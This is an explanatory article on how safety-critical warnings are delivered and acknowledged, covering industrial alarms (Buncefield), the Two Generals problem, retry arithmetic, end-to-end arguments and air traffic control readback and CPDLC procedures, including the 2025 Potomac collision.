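# Reliable delivery and acknowledgement of safety-critical warnings to people and automated systems

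## The path of a warning from detection to action

A safety warning is a message that a hazard exists or is developing and that the recipient should act. Refineries, cockpits, railways, power grids and hospitals depend on such messages, often called "alarms" or "alerts". The International Society of Automation (ISA), which writes standards for industrial control, includes the need for action in its definition of an alarm. *Getting the most from your safety alarms* (Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, 2016) gives that definition as an audible or visible sign to the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response".

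The warning chain consists of the sensors, links, software, people and machines that connect the detection of a hazard to the action against it. For example, petrol flowing into a storage tank may rise past a limit set some way below the top. A gauge registers this (the hazard is detected), and the control system puts a message on the plant's network (sent). A computer in the control room receives the message (received by a system), sounds a horn and lights a line on a screen (presented). The operator hears the horn (noticed), works out which tank is overfilling and what to do (understood), and closes the inlet valve (acted on). The level then stops rising (action confirmed). A failure at just one of these eight stages can be enough to cause a spill.

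### Where the chain breaks

Detection failed at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, on 11 December 2005. *Buncefield*, by the UK regulators of major-hazard sites (the COMAH Competent Authority), reports that the gauge on Tank 912 stuck at 03:05 while petrol kept flowing in. The displayed level stayed below the gauge's three alarm points, so none of its alarms could sound. A separate high-level switch should have closed the valves and sounded a final alarm, but it failed because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its check lever in the working position. The installers had apparently taken the padlock for an anti-tamper device. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents. Tanker drivers and members of the public who had noticed a vapour cloud gave staff their first warning. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 06:01, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from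 the pump probably set off the explosion, which injured more than 40 people.

The gauge and the switch at Buncefield were separate devices. By contrast, *Overfill of vapour recovery units*, published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, describes a unit whose overfill protection depended on the ordinary control system, so one failure disabled both.

Sending a warning is much harder when people must decide whether to send it than when a wire connects the gauge to the control room. Mileti and Peek (2000) trace the steps for a nuclear power plant. The plant's staff detect an abnormal condition, judge whether it threatens the public and choose whom to notify. Emergency managers then decide whether the risk justifies a public warning and how to deliver it. Any of these decisions can leave the public unwarned about a known hazard.

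A warning can be sent and still not arrive. Lindell and Perry (2012) note in *The Protective Action Decision Model* that mountains block the signal of the US government's weather radio along parts of the Oregon coast, so receivers there cannot pick up warnings. Their other example is a failure of presentation in Saragosa, Texas, where an English-language station broadcast tornado warnings and residents who routinely listened to Spanish-language stations missed them. In control rooms, presentation usually fails because an operator has deliberately hidden the alarm. Alarm software commonly lets operators "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a time, and a real alarm can occur during that time.

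An alarm on the screen may still go unnoticed because the room is empty or because too many other alarms came with it. Misunderstanding is harder to guard against, and Helios Airways flight 522 is the standard case. The Boeing 737 failed to pressurise after take-off in 2005, and a warning horn sounded. On that aircraft, the same intermittent horn also signalled a wrong configuration for take-off. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 Cabin Altitude Warning Confusion* (2009), a bulletin of the European aviation regulator, the crew took the horn for a false take-off warning. Lack of oxygen was already impairing their ability to interpret the warning, and it then incapacitated them. None of the 121 people on board survived, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. EASA lists later cases of confusion on the same aircraft type, including one in which the pilots at first thought the horn was a cell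 phone.

Action can fail even when the operator has understood the warning. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which the UK's Process Safety Leadership Group wrote after Buncefield, warns that operators may hesitate to shut down a transfer if they could be criticised for it later. It also tells designers planning for a tank's second, higher alarm to assume that the response to the first one failed, because "the valve did not close or the wrong valve closed". Closing the wrong valve is also the typical failure of confirmation, since the operator believes the job is done and will not learn otherwise unless somebody checks the tank.

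### What an acknowledgement proves

Senders want to know how far along this path a warning has got. They can learn this from three different signals, all of which people often call "acknowledgement".

A machine acknowledgement is an automatic reply that the receiving system has the message and can present or process it. It proves that the link worked in both directions at that moment, but not that anyone was there to read the message. Air traffic controllers and cockpits exchange text messages over a data link, and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, lists the machine's reply, called a "logical acknowledgement", separately from crew answers such as WILCO ("will comply"). A controller who is unsure whether a clearance arrived must keep protecting the airspace concerned until the crew gives an appropriate operational response.

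An operator acknowledgement is a person's signal that they have noticed the warning, typically a key press that silences the horn. The OPC Foundation, which publishes a widely used specification for exchanging data between industrial systems, defines "Acknowledge" as an operator action "that confirms recognition of an Alarm". It does not confirm that the operator understood the alarm, so a pilot who mistakes the cabin horn for a take-off warning and silences it has still acknowledged it. WILCO ("will comply") also promises action, but the action has yet to be taken.

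Action confirmation is evidence that a person or system took the required action. The weaker form is a report, such as the OPC Foundation's "Confirm", in which the operator informs the system that a corrective action has been taken. An operator who has unknowingly closed the wrong valve will still send that message. The stronger form is an observed effect, such as a level that stops rising or a flow meter that falls to zero. The observation should come from an instrument other than the one that raised the warning, because a stuck sensor can look the same as a successful action. At Buncefield, the fault was itself a flat level reading, which on that gauge would have looked the same as a successful shut-off.

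If no acknowledgement arrives, the sender cannot tell from the silence alone whether the warning was lost, the reply was lost, or the recipient is busy acting on the warning, for example by closing a valve. The sender can resend the warning or fall back on a preset safe action.

### The time budget

All of this takes time, and the hazard sets the limit. The time budget of a warning runs from the first detectable sign of the hazard to the last moment at which action still prevents harm, where the action counts as complete only once it has taken physical effect. The warning is useful if

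detection + transmission + presentation + decision + action + physical response ≤ time available.

"Decision" here includes noticing and understanding the warning. "Physical response" is the time the equipment takes to act after the command, such as the time for a valve to move or a train to brake.

Process engineers call the right-hand side the process safety time. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate it by dividing the distance between the alarm point and the dangerous value by the speed at which the process covers that distance:

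process safety time = (dangerous value − alarm set point) ÷ rate of change.

One worked example in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* describes a tank that is 20 metres high, holds 10,000 cubic metres and fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. Each metre of height holds 500 cubic metres, so at that rate the level rises 2.4 metres an hour. If the high-level alarm point is 0.6 metres below the top, the tank overflows 15 minutes after the level passes it. The minutes in the following table are illustrative and assume that somebody must close a valve by hand at the tank. The last two columns show what happens if the message waits ten minutes in a queue before it reaches the control room.

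| Stage | What happens | Minutes | Done at minute | Done at minute, with a 10-minute delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The gauge registers the level and the software rules out a passing surge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Transmission | The message travels to the control room | 0.5 | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Presentation | The horn sounds and the screen shows the alarm | 0.5 | 2 | 12 |
| Decision | The operator notices, identifies the tank and chooses the valve | 3 | 5 | 15 |
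| Action | A worker goes to the tank and closes the valve | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Physical response | The flow stops | 1 | 11 | 21 |

Without the delay, the flow stops at minute 11, four minutes before the overflow. With the delay, the operator decides on the right valve just as the petrol reaches the top, and the flow stops six minutes later. At 20 cubic metres a minute, 120,000 litres overflow. Everything in the warning was correct, including the high level, the tank and the need to close the valve.

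When the horn sounds at minute 12, three minutes remain, but walking to the valve and stopping the flow take six, so the operator would be too late even if they decided instantly. Decision, action and physical response together need nine minutes, so the horn must sound by minute 6 for the operator to stop the flow in time. After that, a different response is needed, such as stopping the supply pump from the control room or clearing people from the area. The ten-minute delay has the same effect whether it comes from a slow sensor, a slow network or an operator on a break.

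Four spare minutes is not a comfortable margin by most published guidance. In *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, Bridges (2017) says the time allowed for the operator's response should be at most half the process safety time, but more than ten minutes for work out in the plant and more than five for work done entirely from the control room. Half of the tank's 15 minutes is seven and a half, so the tank passes if the operator can close the valve from the control room and fails if somebody has to walk to it. Akintoye and Harrow cite a minimum of 20 to 30 minutes for safety alarms, from the 2007 edition of EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems. When they simulated a distillation column at a petrochemical plant, the times for the hazards they report were well below that minimum, and they concluded that an alarm could not count as an effective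 layer of protection there. According to *Response Time To Tank Level Alarms*, by the sensor maker APG, the American Petroleum Institute's standard on tank overfill has default minimums of 45 minutes for one category of tank and 30 for another, though companies may document their own figures.

The British guidance allows much shorter times if the company can support them. In one of its examples, a company uses ten minutes for all its tanks, based on timed emergency exercises. In another, an automatic trip stops the flow within two minutes, including time to close a second valve remotely if the trip fails. Measured times are better evidence than a default, but exercises tend to make responses look faster than they would be in a real emergency. The same guidance sets a walk-through with operators as the minimum, with time added for uncertainty, hesitation and communication problems. The large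 defaults are probably a crude allowance for what drills leave out. Automated systems need their own allowance. The American Bureau of Shipping's *Guidance Notes on Response Time Analysis for Programmable Electronic Alarm Systems* (2018) cover how to show that a ship's alarm system meets its deadlines under the worst operating conditions, since average response times reveal little about performance in those conditions.

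If the time budget is too tight, a designer can speed up a stage or warn earlier. Moving the alarm point on the example tank from 0.6 to 1.2 metres below the top doubles the available time to 30 minutes, but makes 300 cubic metres of storage unavailable for normal filling.

### Who or what receives the warning

The middle of the inequality depends on the recipient. A trained operator sits in front of the display, knows the response from practice and answers through the same controls that stop the hazard. Bridges asks for enough practice to keep the operator's chance of not completing the response in time below one in ten, which may mean a drill for each operator and each alarm every year. An on-call engineer gets the warning as a call or a phone notification, perhaps while asleep, and can acknowledge it with a tap long before they can act on it.

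Members of the public have usually had no drill, and most channels that reach them don't let them reply. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) reports that people almost always delay protective action after an alert, because they first seek confirmation from others, which researchers call "milling", and then gather their families and prepare. Milling happens whatever the hazard, the technology or the source. Lindell and Perry add that an ambiguous message can keep people searching for information until it is too late to act. For a public warning, the decision may therefore take up the largest share of the time from detection to action, and the sender can shorten it by stating exactly what to do, where and by when.

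A deterministic machine, such as the trip that closes a valve at a set level, needs no time to decide and responds the same way to every signal. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) defines the time available to it as the interval between the trip point and the design limit of the equipment. A simple trip therefore also shuts the plant down on a false reading, whereas Bridges points out that a person can diagnose the false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown.

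An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. The surrounding software delivers a warning by adding text to the model's input, often only between actions. A text reply accepting the warning does not prove that the agent's next action will change.

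## What a message link can and cannot guarantee

If a link can lose messages, no number of confirmations can make both sides certain that they agree. Computer scientists proved this in the 1970s.

### The Two Generals problem

Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published an early form of the problem in 1975, and Gray (1978), in *Notes on data base operating systems*, gave it the military setting that made it famous. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, describe two divisions of an army on two hilltops, with the enemy in the valley below. The divisions win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no prior plan and can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to make the trip and may be captured. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too.

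General A sends the message "attack at dawn". A cannot know that it arrived, so B sends back a confirmation. Now B is unsure whether the confirmation arrived, and B knows that A will not attack without it. A would have to confirm the confirmation, and so on. The proof that no cleverer exchange would help assumes that one exists and then takes it apart:

1. Suppose some exchange of messages guarantees that the generals attack together.
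2. Whoever sends the last message gets no reply to it, so that general must attack whether or not it arrives.
3. The generals always attack together, so the other general must also attack whether or not it arrives.
4. The last message therefore makes no difference, and the exchange works without it.
5. The same argument removes the message before that, and so on until none is left. But without any messages B has never heard of the plan, so the exchange cannot have worked.

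The generals cannot agree even when every message gets through, because each must allow for the possibility that the last one failed. Halpern and Moses describe this in terms of knowledge. After one message B knows the plan, and after the reply A knows that B knows it. Each delivered message adds at most one such layer of knowledge, but a guaranteed joint attack requires infinitely many, a state called common knowledge.

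### What remains possible

The proof shows that two sides cannot reach shared certainty over a link that may lose any message, but most warnings don't require it. Suppose a leak requires a pipeline company to stop a pump at one end of a pipe and close a valve at the other. Closing the valve while the pump runs could burst the pipe, but stopping the pump while the valve is open would not. The pump station can stop its pump as soon as the warning arrives and then send a confirmation, and the valve closes only after that confirmation arrives. If the link loses the confirmation, the pump is off and the valve stays open, which is not ideal but won't burst the pipe. The rule is safe because each side can follow it without knowing what the other side knows.

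A more reliable link also makes stronger guarantees possible. If it delivers every message within a known window, Halpern and Moses show that everyone can learn of the message within that window, which is enough for actions that may happen slightly apart. If it may lose every message, no useful protocol can guarantee even that when one general attacks, the other will eventually attack too. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, computers can eventually agree "provided nodes eventually recover". That condition is often acceptable for databases, but not for a warning about a tank that will overflow in 15 minutes, because the recovery may come too late.

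The generals can also accept a small risk of attacking alone. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) studies a method by Varghese and Lynch that uses a fixed number of message rounds, R. One general draws a random number from 1 to R and includes it in the messages. Each general counts the layers of confirmation they have reached and attacks only if that count is at least the number drawn. The two counts never differ by more than one, so at most one number can make one general attack without the other, and the chance of drawing it is 1 in R. The risk is therefore at most 10% with ten rounds and 1% with a hundred. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no method can do better in this setting.

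That is slow progress for so many messages, but the guarantee holds even for the worst pattern of losses, provided the pattern does not depend on the number drawn. Simple repetition works far better if a link loses messages at random. It is difficult to know whether a link does so, and *A computer scientist looks at game theory* cautions that the probability of loss is often hard to characterise in the situations that the generals represent.

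### Duplicates, late arrivals and "exactly once"

A sender that repeats a warning until the recipient acknowledges it may deliver duplicates, because the link can carry the warning and lose only the acknowledgement. This is called at-least-once delivery, and it gets the warning through if the link recovers. The alternative, at-most-once delivery, sends the warning only once, which prevents duplicates but means the warning may be lost. Safety warnings generally need at-least-once delivery, since a missing warning does more harm than a duplicate.

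"Exactly-once" delivery would be better still, but Dahlin's university lecture notes, *CS 439*, list it among the goals that run into the generals' problem. Suppose a controller receives the command "open the relief valve for ten seconds". If it records the command as done and crashes before opening the valve, it will ignore the repeated command and the valve will never open. If it opens the valve and crashes before recording that it did, it will open the valve again when the command is repeated. Engineers usually use "exactly once" to mean at-least-once delivery to a recipient that discards the copies, which works only as long as the recipient's record matches what it has done.

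The network cannot discard all duplicate warnings by itself. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) point out in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* that a network can suppress duplicates it creates, but when an application gives up waiting and resends its request, the network handles the second request as a new message. Only the application can recognise the two as the same. The sender therefore needs to put the same identifier on every copy of a warning, so that the recipient doesn't count the copies as separate hazards. The acknowledgement should carry the identifier too, or the sender could mistake a late reply to yesterday's warning for a reply to today's.

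Sequence numbers let the recipient tell the order in which messages were sent. If message 18 arrives after message 16, the recipient knows that 17 is missing and can ask for it. The numbers also stop a delayed "level normal" from cancelling a newer "level high". This matters most when a system has backup paths, because messages sent by different routes can easily overtake each other.

A link that keeps retrying may deliver a warning so late that it does more harm than no warning. For example, "Leave by the north gate" may arrive after the fire has reached that gate. Each instruction therefore needs an expiry time, after which the recipient must no longer act on it. The sender's and recipient's clocks have to agree reasonably closely, because a recipient whose clock is five minutes slow will accept an instruction for five minutes too long. An expired warning is still evidence of a hazard,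 so the recipient should ask for the current state instead of silently deleting the message.

Finally, the action should be harmless when repeated. "Close valve 4" has the same result however many copies arrive, but "switch valve 4 to its other position" leaves an open valve closed after three copies and open after two. "Set the flow to 600" is likewise safer than "reduce the flow by 200". Commands still need to expire, because a late copy of "close valve 4" can shut a valve that somebody has since reopened for good reason.

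### The arithmetic of retries

If a link loses 5% of messages, and each loss is independent of the others, the chance that three attempts all fail is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or 0.0125%, which is one warning in 8,000. Now suppose that the whole link is also down 1% of the time, and that an outage lasts longer than the sender can keep trying. During an outage every attempt fails together, so with n attempts

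chance of failure = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05ⁿ.

| Attempts | Failure with independent loss only | Failure if the link is also down 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.00% |

A second attempt is well worth making on either link. On the link with outages, further attempts barely reduce the failure rate. A designer who knew only the 5% figure would underestimate that link's failure rate after three attempts by a factor of about 80.

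The effect of outages depends on how long each one lasts. A link that is down one per cent of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. If those hours are made up of ten-second interruptions, a sender who spaces attempts half a minute apart will usually get through, as long as the time budget allows the wait, but spacing the attempts will not help if a broken cable causes all 88 hours at once.

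A second link protects against outages, but it helps less when the same faults can take down both links. In *Distributed 1*, lecture slides on operating systems, Kubiatowicz (2024) calls independence of failures the key idea behind availability figures. Two independent links that are each down 1% of the time are both down 0.01% of the time, or one hour in 10,000. If a tenth of each link's downtime instead comes from a shared power supply, those outages alone take down both links 0.1% of the time, and chance overlaps of the remaining outages add about 0.008%. Both links are then down for nearly eleven times as long as they would be if they failed independently. Adding a third link on the same power supply would remove most of the 0.008% but would not reduce the 0.1% caused by the power supply.

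A common-cause failure disables several message paths at once. These failures are easy to overlook because the paths look different to the people who use them. A text message and a phone call to an on-call engineer both need the same charged phone. Two network providers may rent fibre in the same trench, and two alarm services may run on the same cloud vendor or depend on the same login system. Asking which single failure would disable every path is more useful than counting the paths. The hazard itself can cause such a failure. A flood that threatens a pumping station may also cut its power, so a link that is down 1% of the time on average could be down far more often when someone needs to send a warning.

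### Whose acknowledgement counts

A warning may pass through a site controller, a company network and a messaging service before it reaches an engineer's phone. Each of these can send back an acknowledgement, so the sender has to decide which one to rely on.

Saltzer and colleagues answer this with the end-to-end argument. Some functions of a communication system can be carried out completely and correctly only with the help of the applications at its two ends, so building them into the network cannot replace a check at the ends. Their oldest example is acknowledgement. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned a small message to the sender whenever it delivered a message to the destination computer. The network could use this to control congestion, but it was never very helpful to applications. Plenty could go wrong between delivery and action, so the sender's application needed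 confirmation of whether the destination had acted on the message, which only the application there could provide.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network at MIT that checked each packet of data for errors on every hop between gateways. Programmers took this to mean that transmission was reliable, but nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it passed on, and the checks missed these errors because they occurred between hops. Over time, the gateway corrupted source files of an operating system, and the owners had to find the damage by comparing the files with old printed listings.

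A warning's endpoint is the person or machine that can act on the hazard. If that is an engineer, a "delivered" receipt from a messaging service cannot replace the engineer's reply. Intermediate receipts are still useful afterwards because they show how far the warning got before it stopped.

Retries inside the network are also useful. If a warning crosses five hops and each loses 1% of messages, about 5% never arrive, and repeating a message on the hop that lost it is faster than starting again from the sensor. Saltzer and colleagues accept such measures as performance improvements, but they note that extra reliability can do harm in a live phone call. Retransmitting every damaged packet delays the packets behind it, and callers would rather hear a brief crackle than wait. A link that always delivers in strict order could likewise hold back a new warning while it resends an old status report.

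The end-to-end argument has an exception relevant to alarm centres. If the receiving system accepts responsibility for the action along with the message, the sender sometimes needs no further reply. According to Saltzer and colleagues, this may not be enough if the final recipient might fail or refuse to act. Both can happen with a warning, since a valve can jam and an engineer can disagree with an alarm. Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, adds trust as a criterion for where to place a function. On that view, a company might let a staffed control room that it runs and regularly tests take over a warning, but refuse to rely on a receipt from an outside vendor.

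### What a sender should do about silence

A sender that gets no acknowledgement can't tell whether the warning arrived, so it has to respond the same way in either case. Wrongly assuming delivery means nobody deals with the hazard, while wrongly assuming non-delivery leads to a duplicate warning or an unnecessary plant shutdown. For a serious hazard, the first mistake usually does much more harm, so the sender must assume the warning did not arrive and choose the safer action.

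The assumption that silence means the warning never arrived is more likely to be right when the link has more outages. Suppose, using the figures from the retry example, that the link loses 5% of messages in each direction and that the recipient answers every copy at once. With no outages, three attempts all go unanswered about 0.09% of the time, and in 87% of those cases at least one copy did arrive. The assumption would usually be false, but acting on it would cause a needless response only about once in 1,250 warnings. If the link is down 1% of the time, all three attempts go unanswered about 1.1% of the time, and in 93% of those cases the warning never arrived.

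The time budget determines how long the sender can keep trying. In the tank example from the previous section, the horn must sound by minute 6 to leave time for someone to close the valve by hand before the tank overflows at minute 15. A message takes a minute to arrive and sound the horn, so a control system that repeats the warning every minute from minute 1 has five useful attempts. An automatic trip that stops the flow within two minutes must start by minute 13, and preferably somewhat earlier. An operator's acknowledgement at minute 6 is a good reason to delay the trip, but only evidence that the flow has stopped justifies cancelling it.

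Stopping is not always the safer action. An aircraft cannot stop and wait, so air traffic controllers keep protecting the airspace after an unconfirmed clearance. The action must also be safe if the recipient did get the warning and is already responding. In the pipeline example, closing the valve without confirmation from the pump station would be unsafe if the pump were still running.

The recipient cannot be sure that the acknowledgement arrived either, and should act without waiting for a reply to it. Both sides therefore need to know the fallback before the link fails. Halpern and Moses describe two machines with synchronised clocks that send each other "OK" at fixed intervals, each stopping as soon as an expected "OK" fails to arrive. If the link loses a message, the machine expecting it detects the loss at once, and the other detects it one interval later, when the next "OK" does not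 arrive. Heartbeats, regular messages whose absence reveals a dead link or system, rely on the same idea.

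## How pilots and controllers confirm messages

Air traffic controllers give instructions that a crew must follow within minutes or seconds, and they need to know whether the crew has understood. Over voice radio, the pilot repeats the instruction. Over a text link, the aircraft's computer automatically confirms receipt, and the crew then accepts or refuses the instruction with a standard reply. The two methods fail in different ways, so controllers use each as a backup for the other.

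### The voice loop

The controller says the aircraft's call sign and an instruction, such as "descend to 11,000 feet". The pilot repeats both, which is called a readback. The controller compares the readback with what they intended and corrects any mistake. If the readback is right, the controller usually says nothing more about it.

A readback confirms more than a reply of "received" because the pilot repeats the content of the message. A pilot who heard 10,000 instead of 11,000 will read back 10,000, and the controller can correct the error before the aircraft reaches the wrong height. A readback can also reveal that the controller misspoke, although people tend to hear what they expect to hear and may miss the mistake.

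A mistake goes uncorrected only if the pilot reads back the wrong thing and the controller fails to notice. Suppose, for illustration, that pilots get one readback in 100 wrong and controllers miss a quarter of those errors. One instruction in 400 would then be read back wrong and not corrected. A busy frequency probably raises both rates, since pilots mishear more and controllers have less attention for listening. If both rates doubled, uncorrected errors would quadruple to one instruction in 100.

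The loop can also fail at its last step. Silence from the controller means that the readback was correct, so a pilot who misses a correction has no reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

### A blocked instruction over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter crew missed parts of two messages about the jet in the two minutes before the collision, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

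Before a US Army helicopter and PSA Airlines Flight 5342 collided, one controller was handling both aircraft on separate frequencies. Both crews could hear him, but neither could hear what the other said to him. Just under two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew that a jet at 1,200 feet was circling to land on runway 33. The crew did not hear the word "circling". Bramble (2026), who led the investigation's human-performance group, blames static in the presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* and suggests that the word might have helped the crew anticipate the jet's path. The instructor pilot replied that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, in which the crew keeps clear of the other aircraft by eye. The controller agreed. The jet was then 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five airplanes approaching from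 the south in the dark. Bramble thinks the instructor pilot was probably looking for an airplane on its way to runway 1, because only 5 to 7% of northbound arrivals landed on runway 33.

Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller asked whether the crew had the jet in sight. Three seconds later he told them to pass behind it. As he spoke, one of the helicopter pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "two five pass behind that". The crew heard only the start of their call sign and then the jet's type. Neither the controller nor the crew knew that the instruction had been blocked. The instructor pilot replied that he had an aircraft in sight and again requested visual separation, and the controller approved it about 15 seconds before the collision.

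That reply was not a readback because it did not mention passing behind anything. In principle, the omission could have alerted the controller, but the reply also answered the question he had asked five seconds earlier, so he may have had little reason to notice. Voice messages carry no identifier that links a reply to a particular transmission. When a controller sends two messages in quick succession, a reply to one can easily be mistaken for a reply to both.

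It is far from clear that the missing words would have prevented the collision. Bramble says only that hearing "pass behind" might have led the crew to ask a question or search more widely. The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists the placement of the helicopter route close to a runway approach, the FAA's failure to act on earlier recommendations, overreliance on visual separation, the controllers' workload and other failings, but it does not mention the blocked transmission.

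A perfect readback would not have removed the danger either. About 16 minutes before the collision, the helicopter crew correctly read back the air-pressure setting for their altimeters. The helicopter still flew above the route's 200-foot limit, which the NTSB attributes to altimeter error tolerances that the Army had not told its pilots about. The readback confirmed that the crew had received the correct setting, but it could not show whether the altimeters were accurate.

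After a petition in 1984, the FAA issued two equipment standards to address blocked radio transmissions. The first covers unintentional transmissions, such as those from a stuck microphone switch, and radio manufacturers adopted it widely. The second covers two stations transmitting at once, and only one manufacturer has obtained design approval under it since 1994. The FAA announced plans to cancel the second standard in 2012 but withdrew them in July 2025, citing the collision. No system now in use alerts controllers when two transmissions overlap. The NTSB has recommended technology that alerts controllers, flight crews or both to a possibly blocked message, so that they know to repeat it.

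The NTSB also asked the FAA to study whether airplanes and helicopters handled by the same controller should share a frequency. On a shared frequency, the helicopter crew would have heard the jet's crew accept runway 33 and read back their landing clearance. But with more pilots on one frequency, more will transmit at the same time, so the change could block more messages while making those that get through more useful.

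When a voice channel stays blocked, controllers in Europe can use the text link, which does not depend on that channel. *ATC Data Link Operational Guidance in support of DLS Regulation No 29/2009* (2012), a manual from EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic management, describes a message that asks the crews of all suitably equipped aircraft under a controller to check for a stuck microphone. This message would not have helped over the Potomac, where the interruption lasted less than a second.

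### The life of a data link message

Controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC) carry instructions and requests as text, mostly chosen from a fixed list. The sequence below follows EUROCONTROL's guidance for European airspace. Suppose a controller wants an aircraft at flight level 330, roughly 33,000 feet, to climb to flight level 350.

1. The controller sends "CLIMB TO FL350". The ground system starts a 40-second timer for the automatic receipt and a 120-second timer for the crew's answer.
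2. The avionics receive the message and check that it is acceptable for display. They return a logical acknowledgement, which is the machine acknowledgement in this system.
3. The avionics display the message and notify the crew. A 100-second timer starts on the aircraft.
4. The crew answers WILCO, UNABLE or STANDBY.
5. WILCO or UNABLE closes the exchange. STANDBY keeps it open and restarts the timers on both sides.

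If the crew does not answer within 100 seconds, the aircraft system closes the exchange and notifies both the ground and the crew that it has timed out. The crew then call the controller by voice. If the ground system has received no answer after 120 seconds, it closes its side of the exchange and the controller calls the crew by voice. Requests from pilots work the same way but with longer limits of 250 and 270 seconds, so a crew may wait more than four minutes before the system prompts anyone to use the radio.

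The logical acknowledgement and WILCO are separate messages because each helps the controller locate a different problem.

| What comes back | What the controller can conclude | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| No logical acknowledgement within 40 seconds | The message or the receipt may be lost or late | The system notifies the controller, who can resend the message or use voice |
| A logical acknowledgement, but no answer within 120 seconds | The avionics accepted the message for display, but the crew may not have read it | The exchange closes and the controller uses voice |
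| STANDBY | The crew has seen the message but has not decided | The timers restart |
| UNABLE | The crew will not comply with any part of the message | The exchange closes and the controller needs another plan |
| WILCO | The crew intends to comply with every part | The exchange closes and the controller watches for the climb |

If the avionics sent WILCO automatically, a controller could think the crew had responded when only the computer had. Without logical acknowledgements, the controller would have to wait up to two minutes to discover a broken link. Each local operator can decide whether its controllers see every logical acknowledgement or are alerted only when one is missing. Showing only the missing ones takes less of the controller's attention, but the controller then depends on the timer working.

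Machine-generated acknowledgements are mostly meant for other machines. EASA's *CS ACNS.B.DLS.B1.070 CPDLC uplink messages* (2022), part of the European certification rules for aircraft equipment, requires avionics to be able to receive and process a logical acknowledgement from the ground, but does not list it among the messages they must be able to display to the crew.

Data link messages are text, so they cannot be misheard, and the international procedures that EUROCONTROL reproduces do not require a voice readback unless the responsible authority asks for one. However, a crew accepts a message by replying WILCO, which does not repeat its contents. If a pilot misreads FL350 as FL360, a spoken readback would contain the wrong number, but a WILCO reply would be the same as if the pilot had read the message correctly.

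An exchange can also be closed before the question is settled, because closure means only that the software has no linked reply outstanding. According to the FAA's *Section 3. Advanced Technologies and Oceanic Procedures (ATOP)*, part of the agency's instructions to controllers, the widely used FANS 1/A equipment treats some requests, such as "CONFIRM ALTITUDE", as closed even though the controller still needs an answer.

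The FAA's list of valid answers for FANS 1/A contains no logical acknowledgement, so the step-by-step sequence above does not apply to every aircraft. The same equipment treats most emergency messages from pilots as needing no response, so controllers must find another way to tell the crew that the message arrived. This is awkward because the system is meant for places where voice contact is often poor.

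### Protecting both places at once

Until the crew answers, the controller does not know whether the aircraft in the example is still at flight level 330 or already climbing. The message may have been lost, the crew may be about to refuse, or the climb may have begun before the WILCO reached the controller. To be safe, the controller has to keep other aircraft away from the old level, the new level and everything between them. This is why the FAA requires controllers to keep protecting the airspace until they receive an operational response.

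A logical acknowledgement rules out only the loss of the message, so the controller cannot yet release any airspace. An UNABLE reply lets the controller release the airspace above 330. A WILCO reply rules out a refusal, but the aircraft still needs time to leave its old level. The FAA's message set includes instructions to report leaving an altitude and to report maintaining one. These reports from the crew are the weaker kind of action confirmation.

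Under the European timers, the crew and the ground system can briefly disagree about whether an exchange is still open. Suppose the climb message takes 35 seconds to reach the aircraft and the crew sends WILCO 90 seconds after that, within its 100-second limit. By then, 125 seconds have passed since the controller sent the message, so the ground system has already closed the exchange and the controller is turning to the radio. The crew may start climbing just as the controller decides that the instruction failed. If the controller had given flight level 350 to another aircraft at second 120, the two aircraft could end up at the same height.

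The logical acknowledgement gives an early hint of this problem, because in this case it would also miss its 40-second limit unless it returned within five seconds. To correct an unanswered message by radio, a controller first tells the crew to disregard the CPDLC message, naming its content or type, and then gives the correct instruction. This cancels the old message, so the crew does not have to guess which instruction is current.

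Protecting extra airspace also delays other aircraft, because another crew requesting flight level 340 must wait until the first crew answers. Over an ocean, where aircraft are already widely spaced, slow answers limit how many aircraft can use the best routes and altitudes.

### Instructions that arrive a day late

In 2017, the Iridium satellite network delivered two messages to the wrong flights, according to Ops.Group, an information service for flight crews. The pilot and writer Albright reproduces the Ops.Group account.

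On 12 September, a communications unit on an Alaska Airlines aircraft failed, so the network could not deliver a controller's message. The unit was reset before the next flight, and the network then delivered the stored message. The unit did not detect that the message was old and presented it as a live instruction. Ops.Group understood that the crew obeyed and climbed 1,000 feet. In the other case, a Hawaiian Airlines aircraft switched from Iridium to another satellite network before a message had arrived. When Iridium became active again on the next flight, about 23 hours later, the message appeared as a current instruction. That crew queried it and did not climb.

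Neither message had an expiry time. Both also belonged to earlier flights, so a check of the intended flight might have caught them too.

A message latency monitor gives messages the expiry time they otherwise lack. It compares when the ground system sent a message with when the aircraft received it, and treats the message as invalid if the difference exceeds a limit, which is 40 seconds in European airspace. Even a limit of several minutes would have invalidated a message that was 23 hours old.

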